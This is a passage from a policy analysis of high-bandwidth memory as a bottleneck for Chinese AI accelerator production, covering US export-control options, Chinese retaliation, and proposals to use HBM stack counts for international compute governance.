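This reply is weakest on DRAM. CXMT makes LPDDR5X at scale, though its listed products don't include GDDR, which is the better substitute for HBM in pretraining. Chinese companies can buy bonding tools, and yield is the harder problem in bonding.

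Processor wafers become a limit only at a larger scale than Huawei's. Epoch AI estimates Nvidia's 2026 output at the equivalent of 23 million H100s. Matching that with chips half as fast as an H100 would take 46 million chips. At a 40% yield, that is about 137,000 wafers a month, more than twice SMIC's advanced capacity. SMIC's densest process also has half as many transistors per square millimetre as the one TSMC uses for Rubin, and Epoch AI expects that ratio to persist through 2030.

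HBM supply therefore limits output before processor supply does. By a rough calculation, if Huawei had enough memory for every die in Patel and colleagues' forecast, its 5 million 910Cs would equal about 4 million H100s on paper, or 17% of Nvidia's output instead of less than 4%. Substitution can close part of that gap, and the 950PR has already closed some of it.

Beijing's own requests also suggest that memory is a chokepoint. Free Malaysia Today's *China wants US to relax AI chip-export controls for trade deal* (2025) relays a Financial Times report that Chinese officials wanted the HBM controls eased as part of a trade deal. Patel and colleagues note that the officials did not ask for lithography tools or more access to TSMC. Those requests came before the 950PR, but grey-market HBM prices in October 2026 show that limited HBM supply is still a problem for China.

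### How Washington could respond

Export rules could count memory bandwidth whatever the type of memory, as the April 2025 licence requirement does. This works on foreign GDDR and LPDDR cards but not on a chip that Huawei designs, SMIC makes and CXMT supplies with memory. *Where the Chips Fall*, a study of the Biden-era rules by the think tank CSIS, says policymakers underestimated what developers could do with large numbers of weaker chips. It also says an earlier limit on the speed of links between chips failed because manufacturers could understate the speed or let buyers change it after the sale. Manufacturers may also find ways to avoid bandwidth limits, since Nvidia apparently ran the memory on its card for China just slowly enough to stay under the limit.

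The newest US rule doesn't count memory bandwidth. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), since 19 November suppliers have needed a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that they know gives a Chinese-headquartered company access to more than 12 million TPP, or about 760 H100s. Chips with the DF1000's balance of arithmetic and memory would provide 3.6 times as much memory bandwidth under the same ceiling, and therefore much more decode capacity. Adding a bandwidth ceiling would close that gap. The rule handles substitution better in its requirements for foundries and packaging firms. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that it narrows the ways in which these firms can show that an unapproved designer's advanced logic chip is not a restricted AI chip. Leaving out HBM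 doesn't by itself make such a chip unrestricted.

Tool controls directly affect the Chinese supply chain if allies cooperate. Patel and colleagues report that Japanese and Dutch controls often come six months after American ones or not at all, and that Chinese factories stockpile tools in the meantime. They also want controls to cover all of China, because packaging companies such as JCET and Tongfu could do the etching and stacking for CXMT. They think the restrictions on bonding machines for HBM3 matter less than they seem to, because older machines can do the same job more slowly.

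Of the tools still uncontrolled, hybrid bonding equipment looks like the best target for new controls, because both future HBM and 3D-stacked DRAM depend on it. Controlling it would also hurt production of ordinary flash, which YMTC makes by bonding wafers.

Wider controls on DRAM would be the most expensive option. Blocking foreign LPDDR would hurt Chinese phone makers and their Korean suppliers, and shift sales to CXMT. Blocking GDDR would deny China something it can't yet make in volume, but would disrupt the trade in graphics cards. Adding CXMT to the Entity List, as Patel and colleagues and AI Frontiers recommend, would target its tools instead, but would still affect companies outside China. Geopolitical Monitor reports that Dell and HP have explored using CXMT's memory and that Kingston, Lexar and Adata already buy its chips. CXMT had 10% of world DRAM revenue in the second quarter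 of 2026, according to Counterpoint figures in The Standard's *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields*, and DRAM was already in short supply.

Beijing can also retaliate. Asia Society's *Rethinking the Small Yard, High Fence* describes how China's licensing of rare earths turned export controls into a contest in which both sides have leverage. Patel and colleagues report that the US commerce secretary justified resuming Nvidia's sales to China as necessary to restart rare-earth shipments.

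US policy on selling AI chips to China could matter more than substitution. About 550,000 H200s would have as much total memory bandwidth as all the chips with HBM that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026.

### Counting stacks

HBM could also help governments see who is building large AI systems. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reviews proposals for international agreements, some modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, that would check hardware because computing is easier to detect than data or algorithms. HBM suits this kind of check because few factories make it and each accelerator carries a known number of stacks. US rules already require a version of this check. Sellers who use the exception for slower HBM must account for the stacks that Chinese packaging firms use.

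The most specific proposal concerns clusters. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) points out that every reporting threshold so far has counted only arithmetic. Fifty older A100 chips have about the same processing rate as 16 H100s but more than three times the memory, which lets several sites train a larger model together over slow links. The paper discusses a 2025 proposal to cover any cluster that exceeds 16 H100s in either arithmetic or memory (1,280 GB of HBM). It also discusses a registration threshold of 4,000 GB, set higher to deliberately leave out rendering farms that use GDDR.

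That exemption is also the weakness, as a few systems show.

| System | HBM | Reaches 4,000 GB of HBM? | Exceeds the arithmetic of 16 H100s? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 Rubins | 4,032 GB | Yes | Yes |
| 50 A100s with 80 GB each | 4,000 GB | Yes | No, just below |
| 8,000 GDDR workstation cards | None | No | Yes |
| 1,000 Ascend 950PRs, if Epoch AI is right | None | No | Yes |

The GDDR cluster in the third row could pretrain the trillion-parameter example. A rule using both tests would cover all four systems, so HBM works better as a second test than as a replacement for the first.

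Counting HBM stacks also gives national totals of uneven accuracy. It would miss perhaps 0.5% to 4% of AI accelerators worldwide, measured by power, but half of Huawei's chips in 2026. Epoch AI avoided this error by tracing every kind of memory Huawei could get and comparing the result with reported shipments.

Verification is harder still. If HBM sales reach $60 billion in 2026 at about $13 per gigabyte, the industry will ship roughly 4.5 billion GB that year. The 29,000 H100s needed for a training run of 10²⁶ operations contain 2.3 million GB, or 0.05% of the total. Inspectors who lost track of 1% of the world's HBM could miss about 19 such clusters. Stack counts could show roughly how fast AI computing is growing but couldn't rule out one secret training run.

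### A limit on the pace of AI everywhere

Governments could use scarcity to influence AI developers in any country. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes making access to the latest AI chips conditional on joining an oversight scheme, which only works while the chips are hard to get. Governments could apply the same condition earlier in the supply chain, to HBM, or cap total HBM output to slow the growth of AI. All three leading HBM makers are based in the United States or South Korea.

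*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) considers a similar control, a cap on the speed or number of connections between AI chips. It also cites DeepMind research in which training needed a hundredth of the usual bandwidth between machines, so such a cap could quickly become ineffective.

An HBM cap would erode more slowly, because developers can adopt new training software much faster than factories can build new chips. If governments froze HBM output when AI computing would otherwise grow 2.5-fold a year, moving 12% of the work to other memory would barely matter. Moving 79% would let computing grow almost fivefold, which is about 20 months of growth, before the cap limited it again. The 20-month estimate applies only if replacement chips and DRAM are plentiful, which they would not be at first.

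Samsung, SK hynix and Micron would gain from supplying that DRAM. A cap on HBM alone would free their wafers for LPDDR and GDDR, so a government trying to slow AI by limiting HBM would soon have to limit ordinary memory too.
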